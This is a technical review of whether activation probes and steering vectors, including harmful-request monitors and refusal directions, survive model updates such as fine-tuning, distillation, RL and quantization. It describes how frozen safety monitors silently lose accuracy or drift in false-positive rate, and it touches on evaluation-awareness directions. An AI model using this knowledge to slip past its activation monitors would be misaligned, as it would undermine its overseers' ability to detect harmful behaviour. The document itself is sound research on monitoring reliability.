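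Applying the frozen probes to the successor models changed the probes' OR-Bench AUC by −0.015 to +0.042 for the distilled models and by +0.011 to +0.053 for the instruction-tuned ones. Refitting still raised AUC in some cases, from 0.755 to 0.815 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B and by almost as much for Llama. Comparing the frozen probes only with their scores on the source models would show an improvement but not this gap.

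At the default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. In the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these benign prompts. A monitor could therefore flag many more of users' harmless requests after an update that barely changed its AUC.

Thresholds didn't carry over between datasets either. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the base models' probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Further training can't be the cause, because this failure occurs within a single checkpoint. A test that compares two checkpoints therefore has to use the same texts for each.

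### A stable AUC with a broken threshold

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. Adding 1 to every benign and harmful prompt's score leaves the AUC unchanged, but the same threshold then flags 9% of benign prompts.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured such shifts for 16 updates to public models, testing two of them on two datasets. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts before the update. After the update, the share of benign prompts flagged had at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fallen by more than half in one. No AUC changed by more than 0.0058.

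The largest increase came between the base version of Mistral-7B v0.1 and its instruction-tuned version. The share of benign prompts that the frozen probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while its AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.911. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught instead fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, although its AUC was still 0.973.

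Most of these changes in the false-positive rate come from changes in the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. When Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, they reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons. Shifting the scores without stretching them did so in only 46.

To correct the threshold, whoever maintains the probe runs stored benign prompts through the new checkpoint and resets it so that the probe again flags 1% of them. With 1,000 such prompts, Shire and Kim brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in the nine tests where they tried this. The method needs no new labels, but it can't improve how the probe ranks prompts. On the successor to the Mistral base model, the reset probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared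 with 39.6% before the update. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), resetting the threshold on 100 benign prompts only partly restored a probe in a version of Llama-3.1-8B with compromised safety training.

### Probes that go stale

Other probes have fared worse than those for XSTest. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and the XSTest contrast on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan then froze the probes and updated the models in 12 ways. Some updates only quantized the weights, storing them at lower precision. Others fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices.

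Quantization lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases, counting each probe at each layer as one case, and fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUC below 0.70.

The results depended heavily on the concept. Across all updates, drops of at least 0.05 occurred in 57% of cases for personal information, 36% for harmful requests and 8% for XSTest. This largely reconciles Duan's results with those of Tsatsos, whose probes used the same XSTest contrast. The stability Tsatsos found may be due more to that dataset than to a general property of probes.

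The choice of layer probably contributed too. Duan tested six fixed layers, whereas Tsatsos picked layers where reading worked well in the source. Shire and Kim's results also suggest that layer choice matters, since their AUCs hardly changed at the selected layers but fell by as much as 0.106 at others.

In most cases where Duan's old probes failed, the new activations still contained the information. Retraining the probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases examined. Duan also used unlabeled prompts to fit maps from the new activations back to the old ones, then applied the frozen probes to the mapped activations. In a further test, this repaired all 111 stale probes by a lenient criterion, which required a probe to regain half of its lost AUC or exceed an AUC of 0.70. Random maps and maps fitted on mismatched prompts made the probes perform worse. The old probes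 therefore had counterparts that worked on the new activations.

Such a map doesn't necessarily restore the threshold, so someone who realigns a probe still has to recalibrate it. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map, and one left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every model pair they tested.

### Refitted probes before and after reinforcement learning

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether a direction separating reasoning problems from factual questions stays the same during reinforcement learning, because some methods hold such a direction fixed while they train the model. Nabi compared two checkpoints of Qwen3-0.6B using only refitted probes. The later checkpoint had been trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores several answers to the same question relative to one another.

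The texts were 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. Probes trained separately on each checkpoint had an AUC of 1.00. But the cosine similarity between the two checkpoints' mean differences averaged only 0.453 over the 28 layers, and that between their probes' weight vectors averaged 0.445. Nabi concludes that GRPO preserved the information but substantially changed its geometry.

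This doesn't show that the old direction stopped working, because Nabi never applied a frozen probe. With classes this far apart, a frozen probe could do well even after a large rotation. If the refitted probe had a d′ of 6, the round-cloud model would give the frozen one a d′ of 2.7 and an AUC of 0.97. Even within the base checkpoint, the mean difference and the probe's weight vector had a cosine of only about 0.73 near layer 15, although both separated the classes almost perfectly.

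A classifier based on word counts also solved the task almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.991, so the probes may have detected mathematical vocabulary rather than anything specific to reasoning. Text length was much less predictive, with an AUC of 0.66.

It is also unclear whether GRPO caused the rotation. Nabi describes the earlier model as a "custom Qwen3-0.6B base implementation" and took the later one from a public repository. Qwen publishes a pretrained checkpoint, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and a post-trained one, Qwen3-0.6B. According to *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger*, the GRPO run started from the post-trained checkpoint. If Nabi's earlier model was the pretrained one, the comparison covers all of Qwen's post-training as well as GRPO.

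If it was instead the post-trained checkpoint, a cosine of 0.45 would be surprising, because the run lasted 180 steps and raised accuracy on a school mathematics test only from 56.3% to 60.7%. In the reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos examined, the safety direction kept a cosine of at least 0.999 with the base model's.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar contrast in OLMo 3. For each checkpoint, they computed the mean difference between prompts that mention a real user and prompts that mention an AI evaluator. The directions from the SFT, DPO and final reasoning checkpoints had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) with the base checkpoint's direction, so the big change came with SFT.

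A mismatch between Nabi's two checkpoints is therefore a plausible explanation, as is a difference in the custom implementation. Reinforcement learning can still change activations enough to matter, and Tsatsos warns that checkpoints that barely changed can't settle the question. But Nabi's cosine does not reliably measure what GRPO does. A much better test would apply the frozen direction to both the GRPO checkpoint and its direct parent.

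### Output accuracy and probe accuracy in OLMo

A probe can also keep working while the model's answers get worse. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list that paired entities with one-token tasks, followed by distracting text and a request for one entity's task. They tested whether a probe on the last token of the request could identify the correct task. The probe's position matters in such comparisons. Laubrock found that after post-training, authorship probes changed little at the text itself but worked less well at the answer position in four of six model families.

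In OLMo 2 7B, wrong answers fell from 194 in 400 trials at the base checkpoint to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 at the final checkpoint. The accuracy of refitted probes rose from 78.7% to 95.3% with SFT and then leveled off. No frozen probe from the base checkpoint was tested on the later ones, so the rise doesn't show whether the base checkpoint's directions could still read the concept.

The two measures diverged in a version of OLMo 3 7B trained directly from the base checkpoint with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Over 2,400 training steps, the share of correct answers with ten pairs in the prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of refitted probes showed no clear trend. With only five checkpoints, a modest decline in probe accuracy could easily have gone undetected.

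Another measurement, also across GRPO training on code, included a frozen probe, whose accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. Here the refitted probes got worse too, but only from 86.4% to 79.2%, so the old probe had clearly become less suitable. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the gap can't be divided into a part due to rotation and a part due to lost information. The public release also lacks the raw data and code behind these post-training results, which makes them hard to check.

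When a probe finds the right answer but the model gives the wrong one, the information may still have reached the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which the correct answer is either 0 or 1. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0. It gives answer 1 a score of −2 when 0 is correct and −1 when 1 is correct. The model therefore always answers 0, but the correct answer can always be worked out from its scores.

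A fairer test therefore compares a probe trained on the last activation with one trained on the model's scores for all candidate answers. In the final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, a small model with public pretraining checkpoints, the two probes did about equally well on the 193 trials the model got wrong. The first identified the correct answer in 14% of them and the second in 18%. However, the probes had only 20 training examples per candidate answer, so this test could have missed a real difference.

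## Testing whether the old direction still changes behavior

A steering test can mislead in ways that a reading test can't. The push along the old direction may be too weak to show an effect, or so strong that the model stops writing sensible text. The behavior may also change only because almost any push of that size would change it. Testing an old steering vector in a new checkpoint therefore requires trying several strengths, comparing the vector with several other directions, and recording what else the push changes.

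### Strength and sign

A researcher first steers the new checkpoint along the old direction at a range of positive and negative strengths, measuring the behavior each time. If the direction still controls the behavior, positive steering should increase it and negative steering should reduce it, with larger effects at greater strengths until the output starts to become incoherent.

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) ran such sweeps with refusal directions in Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tried every whole-number strength up to 8 when adding a direction on benign prompts, and went higher when subtracting one on harmful prompts. For each direction, they recorded how many prompts switched between an answer and a refusal at one or more strengths, and the median of the lowest strengths needed to switch them. They also counted the prompts whose output broke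 at one or more strengths. A test at a single low strength would miss every prompt that switches only at higher strengths.

In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested both positive and negative steering on the same problems. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small distilled model that often interrupts its reasoning to recheck earlier steps. They computed directions for this habit by subtracting the average activation at ordinary solution steps from the average at paragraphs with words such as "wait" or "verify". With answers limited to 1,024 tokens, one of these directions had the following effect on 500 mathematics problems.

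| Strength | −100 | −50 | −20 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 42.6% | 34.8% | 25.8% | 19.2% | 18.2% | 19.0% | 12.6% | 7.0% | 3.8% |

Apart from the tiny pushes of ±1, the effect reverses with the sign and grows with the strength, so the direction matters for the score, but accuracy alone doesn't show why. With such a short length limit, any push that shortens answers helps the score because more of them finish. At positive strengths, the model may be rechecking more or writing nonsense. Counting how often the model rechecks and recording incoherent answers would separate these explanations.

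Zhuang and colleagues then applied an improved version of the vector, without modifying it for them, to two models that other developers had made by further training the distilled model with reinforcement learning. This time the limit was 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Correct answers | Rechecking words per answer |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (source) | 60.8% → 78.4% | 39.1 → 10.7 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% → 81.6% | 76.9 → 39.8 |
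| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% → 81.2% | 35.1 → 14.5 |

The vector still reduces rechecking words in both successors, but by only 48% and 59%, compared with 73% in the source model, so its effect may have weakened. Without vectors extracted from the successors themselves, though, we can't tell how large a reduction was possible.

Sweeping the steering strength also shows whether a vector still works at its old strength, which matters to someone already using it, and whether any strength works, which matters to someone studying the model. Testing only one strength can confuse the two. A vector that fails at its old strength may work at a higher one, for example because the activations have grown, just as resetting a probe's threshold can restore its accuracy.

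Pushing the model very strongly along a direction can hide a real effect. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of games in which the model answers with a letter, describes such a case. The researchers varied which letter stood for which choice to cancel out any preference for one letter. But a very strong push can make the model give the same letter whatever it stands for. If "A" means "cooperate" in half of the prompts, the model then cooperates exactly half of the time, and the average can look as if steering had no effect.

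### Comparison directions and equal side effects

The native direction shows how much steering is possible in the new checkpoint. If it works and the old direction doesn't, the old direction is no longer useful for steering. If both fail, the new checkpoint may not respond to a single direction at that layer, or it may already show the behavior so often that steering can't increase it much. In either case, we can't conclude much about the old direction from its failure.

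Steering along random directions shows how much of the effect any direction would produce. The real direction's own contribution is therefore the amount by which its effect exceeds that of random directions, rather than the full change from an unsteered run.

Giving the random direction the same length as the real one may make the comparison too easy, because later layers may largely ignore a random push. A fairer method, which Sadeghi and Becker used for probe and steering directions, is to compare pushes that cause the same KL divergence on unrelated text. For small pushes,

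KL ≈ c·a²,

where a is the strength and c depends on the direction. There is no term proportional to a, because the divergence is zero without a push and can never be negative. Suppose a push of length 1 causes a divergence of 0.016 along the real direction and 0.001 along a random one. The random push must then be four times as long to disturb the model equally.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used both kinds of comparison for seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy, in four instruction-tuned models. It added a third control by shuffling the labels before computing the mean difference. This control is stricter than a random direction because the shuffled direction still lies where the model's activations naturally vary. The real directions had substantially larger effects than all three controls.

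Matching the divergence doesn't show what a push damages, so Raj also limited how much accuracy the steered model could lose on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense. For each behavior and sign, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect within the limit and then tested it on new data. The behavioral effects ranked almost the same on the old and new data, with a rank correlation of 0.945. But to pass the new test, a setting needed both a behavioral effect and acceptable accuracy losses. Only 37.5% of the nonzero settings chosen under a limit of one percentage point passed, compared with 72.7% under a three-point limit.

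Each of these tests used a single checkpoint. A steering strength that was safe in the source model is even less certain to be safe in a successor, so the side effects need to be measured again after every update.

Steering can also have side effects other than changes in accuracy. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also measures fluency, relevance to the instruction and social bias, among other things. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering a model toward social events in its stories reduced two other kinds of event, labeled INTERNAL and WORLD-STATE, by 7 and 10 percentage points at one strength and by 16 and 24 at a higher one. Comparing directions can't replace such measurements. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which covers 67 behaviors in three models, the similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the effect that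 steering one behavior had on another.

### Producing a behavior and depending on a direction

Adding a direction tests sufficiency, or whether a push along it is enough to produce the behavior. The direction is necessary if the behavior stops when the model can no longer use it.

Further training can change whether pushing along a direction causes a behavior without changing whether the behavior depends on that direction, or the reverse. Suppose a base model refuses a request when its activation is high along direction A. If training makes the model also refuse when its activation is high along direction B, pushing along A still makes it refuse harmless requests, but its refusals of harmful ones no longer depend on A. If training instead makes the model refuse only when both values are high, A remains necessary, but pushing along it doesn't make the model refuse a harmless request that scores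 low on B.

If an old steering vector still works on a new checkpoint, that is evidence that the checkpoint responds to the direction, but it doesn't show that the checkpoint relies on the direction. Nearly all the evidence on later checkpoints is about whether steering with the direction is enough to change behavior.

### Truth directions in Llama and Mistral

Du and colleagues ran the fullest test of both reading and steering. They computed truth directions for three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, an SFT version and the final Instruct version. Each direction was the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, taken at layer 12 on the last token of each statement. They computed each direction from five of their six datasets and tested it on the sixth, which contained a different kind of statement.

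The SFT version comes from the separate Tülu 3 project, which fine-tuned the same base model on its own public data, so it is not an earlier stage of the Instruct version. A difference between the two can't show at which stage of Meta's own training a direction stopped working.

For reading, Du and colleagues compared the accuracy of the base model's frozen probe with that of each successor's own probe.

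| Test statements | Base: own probe | SFT: own probe | SFT: base probe | Instruct: own probe | Instruct: base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish words | 97.2% | 98.5% | 98.9% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7% | 92.0% | 93.1% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 94.9% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
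| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base probe did better than the native one in eight of the 12 comparisons. At worst, it lost 2.3 percentage points.

For writing, they gave the model four labeled examples and a new statement, added or subtracted the direction at layers 8 to 12, and measured how far the answer moved. Let P be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) on false statements without steering, and P′ the same average with it. The effect is

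(P′ − P) / (1 − P),

the share of the possible change that steering achieved. If steering moves the average from −0.80 to 0.82, for example, the effect is 1.62/1.80, or 0.90. For true statements, the formula is the mirror image.

| Test statements | Base: own direction | SFT: own direction | SFT: base direction | Instruct: own direction | Instruct: base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
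| Spanish words | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base direction clearly still worked for both reading and steering. Results were similar for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and its Instruct version, where the base probe was at most 0.2 points less accurate than the native probe, and the base direction steered at least as well as the native direction on every dataset. Du and colleagues dropped a Mistral SFT version from the comparison because its results were no better than guessing.

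The steering test lacked some of the usual controls. It added or subtracted the full mean difference, without trying other strengths or random directions. The lack of random directions matters little here, because a push that merely disturbed the model would be unlikely to turn FALSE into TRUE with one sign and TRUE into FALSE with the other. Using only one strength matters more when comparing the base direction with the native one. In Llama, the base direction steered slightly better in 11 of 12 cases, but this could be because the base model's mean difference is longer and therefore gives a stronger push.

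### Refusal directions

For refusal, Du and colleagues took the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. For each model, they tried every layer and several token positions and kept the direction that worked best. They added that direction at the layer it came from while the model answered 100 new harmless requests. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

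| Model | Refusals without steering | With its own direction | With the base direction | Share of the native effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT (Tülu 3) | 1% | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2% | 75% | 9% | 10% |

The last column is the ratio of the two effects after subtracting the refusals without steering from each. With 100 requests, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

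Du and colleagues conclude that the base direction generally can't steer the SFT or Instruct versions effectively. This fits the three chat models in the table but not the SFT version, where the base direction caused refusals more often than in the base model, which had a rate of 59%. The researchers call this case abnormal. They suggest that the SFT version refuses more readily and that preference training may have weakened this tendency in the Instruct version. But the Instruct version was not trained from the Tülu SFT version, so differences in the fine-tuning data could explain the gap just as well. The Tülu direction also made the Instruct version refuse 98% of harmless requests, so that version responds readily to at least one direction from outside its own training.

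The base model's refusal direction lost most of its effect in three chat models but kept most of it in one SFT model. Adding a random direction of the same strength would have shown whether the SFT model refuses after almost any such change to its activations. When the researchers removed the base direction from the SFT model, it refused harmful requests as often as before, so the direction was sufficient for refusal in that model but not necessary.

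Several features of the comparison favored the native directions. The search chose the best layer and token position for each direction in its own model, so a different candidate from the base model might have worked better in the Instruct version. In Llama, the base direction also came from the fourth-to-last token of the prompt, while the Instruct direction came from the last. That difference can't fully explain the result, because in Qwen and Gemma both directions came from the same layer and the last token, and the base direction still did much worse. However, the base models received a simpler prompt template.

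The test again used only one strength, the length of the mean difference. If the base model separates harmful from harmless requests by a shorter distance, its direction is also applied more weakly. Testing a range of strengths would show whether the base direction fails in the Instruct version at every strength or only at this one. Counting opening phrases also doesn't distinguish a sensible refusal from an incoherent answer that begins with "I'm sorry".

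Without a frozen-probe test, the Instruct result doesn't show that a direction can still be read but no longer steer. Du and colleagues report a very low cosine similarity between the base and Instruct refusal directions, but that doesn't establish whether the base direction can still be read. Suppose the Instruct direction separated the two kinds of request with a d′ of 6. Under the round-cloud model, a base direction with a cosine of 0.3 to it would still reach a d′ of 1.8 and an AUC of 0.90, while one with a cosine near zero would do no better than chance. A frozen-probe test would need only the activations for the same requests, with no steering.

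### Harmfulness directions across the training of OLMo 3

OLMo 3 7B has a much longer series of checkpoints. Researchers computed harmfulness directions in 39 of them, from the untrained network through pretraining to the SFT, DPO and final Instruct versions. They computed a separate direction for each of seven kinds of harmful request, including financial crime, violence and invasion of privacy, by taking the difference between the mean activations for those requests and for ordinary instructions. They used layer 15 throughout because harmfulness was easiest to read there in the Instruct version.

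They then used directions from six of these checkpoints to steer the Instruct version at strengths of ±1, ±1.5 and ±2. A language model judged how many answers were refusals and how many were incoherent. Half of the prompts were harmful and half were benign. Without steering, the Instruct version refused about 31% of all the prompts.

Directions from the earliest checkpoints made the output incoherent. Scaling them to the length of the activations still did not make them control refusal reliably, so excessive strength was not the only problem. From about 100,000 pretraining steps onward, small pushes changed the refusal rate in the expected direction, but only modestly. Directions from the post-training checkpoints were much more effective, and even small positive pushes along them could greatly increase refusals.

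This pattern broadly agrees with the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where directions from before post-training can still have some effect on the final model but steer it less well than directions from after post-training. The harmfulness direction changed most between the base and SFT checkpoints, and the later directions closely resembled one another.

Positive pushes raised the refusal rate sharply, sometimes to nearly 100%, but negative pushes lowered it only a little below 31%. So making the activations look more harmful is enough to cause refusals, but refusals of truly harmful requests seem to depend on more than this direction. The researchers caution that refusal is only a stand-in for harmfulness, since earlier work found that models represent the two separately.

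Reading accuracy poorly predicted whether a direction could steer. Each direction, tested in its own checkpoint, separated harmful from ordinary requests almost perfectly, even in the untrained network. An untrained network has no concept of harm, so the probes must have relied on differences in wording. When the researchers had the test prompts rewritten with different vocabulary, the AUC of some early directions fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8.

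These were native readings, however, so they don't show whether the early directions could still read the Instruct version.

### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

The directions so far were differences between average activations. Researchers can also train a steering vector by adjusting its entries step by step until the model behaves as desired, while keeping the model's weights fixed. Trained vectors usually steer much more strongly. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), vectors trained on nine behaviors in 18 models scored 0.68 on average, compared with 0.17 for the best directions computed without training. The untrained directions came close only for writing in bullet points, where they scored 0.88 and the trained vectors scored 0.89.

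Training a steering vector can find any direction that changes the output, whether or not the model represents a concept along it. So if a trained vector still steers the model after an update, that is weak evidence that a mean-difference vector would too.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained one vector for each layer, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to math problems, and then moved each set of vectors unchanged between related models. The table gives the average score, in percent, on six math benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The figures in parentheses give the gain from the transferred vectors as a share of the gain from the model's own vectors.

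| Model receiving the vectors | No vectors | Its own | From base | From Instruct | From Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 0.5 | 22.7 | – | 9.0 (38%) | 7.6 (32%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | 13.4 | 23.8 | 23.2 (94%) | – | 16.6 (31%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 34.1 | 19.5 (36%) | 16.1 (21%) | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 12.0 | 36.4 | – | 20.8 (36%) | 30.0 (74%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 35.8 | 38.9 | 37.5 (55%) | – | 34.8 (−34%) |
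| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 42.8 | 23.4 (32%) | 15.8 (5%) | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.9 | 9.2 | – | 3.2 (28%) | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 3.3 | 21.8 | 17.0 (74%) | – | – |

Vectors from a base model kept 55–94% of the native gain (the gain from the receiving model's own vectors) in the Instruct version, while vectors from the Instruct version kept only 28–38% in the base model. Part of this difference comes from measuring each gain as a share of the native gain. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Instruct version's own vectors add only 3.1 points, so the base vectors' 55% is a gain of just 1.7 points. In the opposite direction, 36% is a gain of 8.7 points. The 34% loss in the same Instruct version is also only one point.

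Results also varied widely across the six benchmarks behind the average. In the Llama Instruct version, the base vectors kept 88% of the native gain on AMC 2023 and 78% on MATH-500, but only 10% on the much harder AIME 2024. On AIME, the base vectors raised the score from 0.5% to 1.1%, while the native vectors raised it to 6.6%. Much of the surviving effect apparently helps with easier problems.

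The Llama result depends on the prompt template. The table's figures come from tests in which both Llama models received the template used to train the base vectors. With another template, the Instruct model scored 11.8 without vectors, 26.1 with its own and 11.7 with the base model's. With the first template, the base vectors produced 74% of the gain that the Instruct model's own vectors did. With the second, they produced about none of it, although the weights were the same. Testing only the second template would have made post-training look responsible for the failure.

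Some of the gains have little to do with mathematical reasoning. The researchers found that a vector trained only at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly made the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding that word to the prompt produced about 75% of the vector's gain. The base model's vectors might also have done little more than make the model's choice of words less random. They raised its score to only 23.4 with random sampling, the method used for the table, while the model without any vectors scores 24.8 if it always picks the likeliest word.

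*Small Vectors, Big Effects* suggests that fine-tuning largely preserves the directions behind better mathematical performance, since vectors often keep a useful effect in related models. That effect could be as simple as a good opening word or a more predictable style. The paper also doesn't test whether the directions can still be read, because a vector trained to raise a score doesn't come with a labeled concept to detect.

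### Suppressing the wrong outputs

A steering vector can improve the intended score in a later checkpoint for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

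A summary score can improve even when steering doesn't reduce stereotypical answers. Suppose a model chooses a stereotypical answer 45% of the time, a fair one 35% and an irrelevant one 20%. Steering eliminates the irrelevant answers and raises the share of fair ones to 55%. The score, calculated as the percentage of fair answers minus the percentage of stereotypical ones, rises from −10 to +10 points, although the model still gives the stereotypical answer 45% of the time.

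Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning concentrates the activations' variation in fewer directions, so that a push along one direction affects several unrelated behaviors at once. A change in the readout alone could have a similar effect. If the hypothesis is right, even the native direction may steer imprecisely in a fine-tuned checkpoint, and an old direction that matches its score may share its side effects. Reporting the rate of each kind of answer, for both directions and at several strengths, would reveal side effects that a single score would hide.

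## When reading survives and steering fails

After further training, a frozen probe can keep nearly all its accuracy while the same vector loses nearly all its effect on the output. This can happen without a large change in how the model represents the concept, as an example with two-entry activations shows.

### A small turn and a lost effect

In the source checkpoint, the class averages differ by (2, 0), and each class forms a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1. The direction is (1, 0). The readout is (1, 0.2), so the output is the first entry plus 0.2 times the second. In the target checkpoint, the averages differ by (1.73, 1), the clouds have the same width, and the readout is (0.05, 1).

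| In the target checkpoint | Old direction, (1, 0) | Native direction, (0.87, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Change in the output per unit of push | 0.05 | 0.54 |

The frozen probe still reads the concept about as well as it did in the source, where its AUC was also 0.92. But a push of length 1 along the old direction raised the output by 1 in the source, and the same push now has only 5% of that effect. It has 9% of the native direction's effect, although the cosine between the two directions is 0.87.

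The old direction equals 0.87 times the native direction plus 0.5 times a perpendicular one, (0.5, −0.87). The class averages don't differ along the perpendicular direction, so that part adds only noise to a probe. In steering, the part along the native direction raises the output by 0.47, but the perpendicular part lowers it by 0.42, for a net increase of 0.05.

More generally, if the old direction lies at an angle θ to the native one, its share of the native steering effect is

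cos θ + k sin θ,

where k is the output's response to a push along the perpendicular direction, divided by its response to a push along the native one. Here k is −1.55. With round clouds, a frozen probe always keeps the share cos θ of the available d′. Steering also depends on k, which can take any value, so the same turn can leave steering intact, abolish it or reverse it.

A stronger push does little to fix this. In the source, a push of length 2 moved an average text of one class to the average of the other. Moving the output as far in the target would take a push of length 40, which is 40 times the standard deviation within a class. A real model would probably write nonsense long before the push got that large.

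### A readout that has moved

In this example, steering fails because the output now depends on a different entry. To check for this in a real model, researchers can compute the gradient g at the old layer and position in both checkpoints, using the same prompts. If the readout has moved, g·v is much smaller than before, while the length of g is about the same. The native direction still steers well at the same layer, position and strength, whereas most other causes would weaken its effect too.

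Steering successfully along g would prove little, because g is by definition the direction along which the output changes fastest, whatever it represents. A change of coordinates can also look just like a moved readout. If the coordinates have changed, a steering vector mapped into the new ones should work where the original vector, copied unchanged, fails.

The base models' refusal directions that failed in some chat models would fit this pattern if they could still read there, which remains unknown.

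### Another layer or position

A probe can find a concept wherever the activations encode it, even where later layers no longer use it. Suppose attention heads at layers 14 to 18 of the original model copy information about whether a statement is true to the end of the prompt, and after further training, heads at layers 8 to 10 do this instead. At layer 12, the activations on the statement still separate true from false, but steering them no longer works because the information has already been copied.

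The native direction for that layer and position would also fail, which distinguishes this case from a moved readout. Native directions would still work at an earlier layer or at the end of the prompt, so researchers can test for this case by steering with them at a range of layers and positions.

### Present but not aligned with the output

Even within one model, whether steering works at all can depend on the layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) examined this with prompts that have a one-word answer, such as "Paris is the capital of". Billa used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a middle layer's activation, skipping the layers in between, and measured how often the correct word ranked first. Billa also trained a small neural network to adjust the activation before that final step, to test whether the answer was present in another form.

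The two measurements define three regimes.

| Small network recovers the answer | Logit lens recovers the answer | Predicted effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No method works, because the concept is not there yet |
| Yes | No | Adding a mean difference fails, but nonlinear methods might work |
| Yes | Yes | Adding a mean difference moves the output toward the answer |

The reasoning behind the middle row starts from the final step, C, which is approximately linear:

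C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v).

A push v therefore raises the probability of a word only if C(v) gives that word a high score. A direction can separate two groups of activations perfectly without raising the word's probability when used as a push.

In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, a trained linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but the logit lens recovered none of the answers up to layer 15. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the probe's most accurate layer raised the target word's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. When Billa steered prompts about London toward Paris, intervening at layer 13 changed nothing, but intervening at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering failed at layer 8 and worked at layer 13.

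Weak pushes probably don't explain these failures. Billa also measured how much random pushes changed the output scores at each layer, relative to the length of the push. The layers most sensitive to random pushes were generally the worst for steering, with a rank correlation of −0.99 for arithmetic. A push at those layers could change the output, but not toward the intended word.

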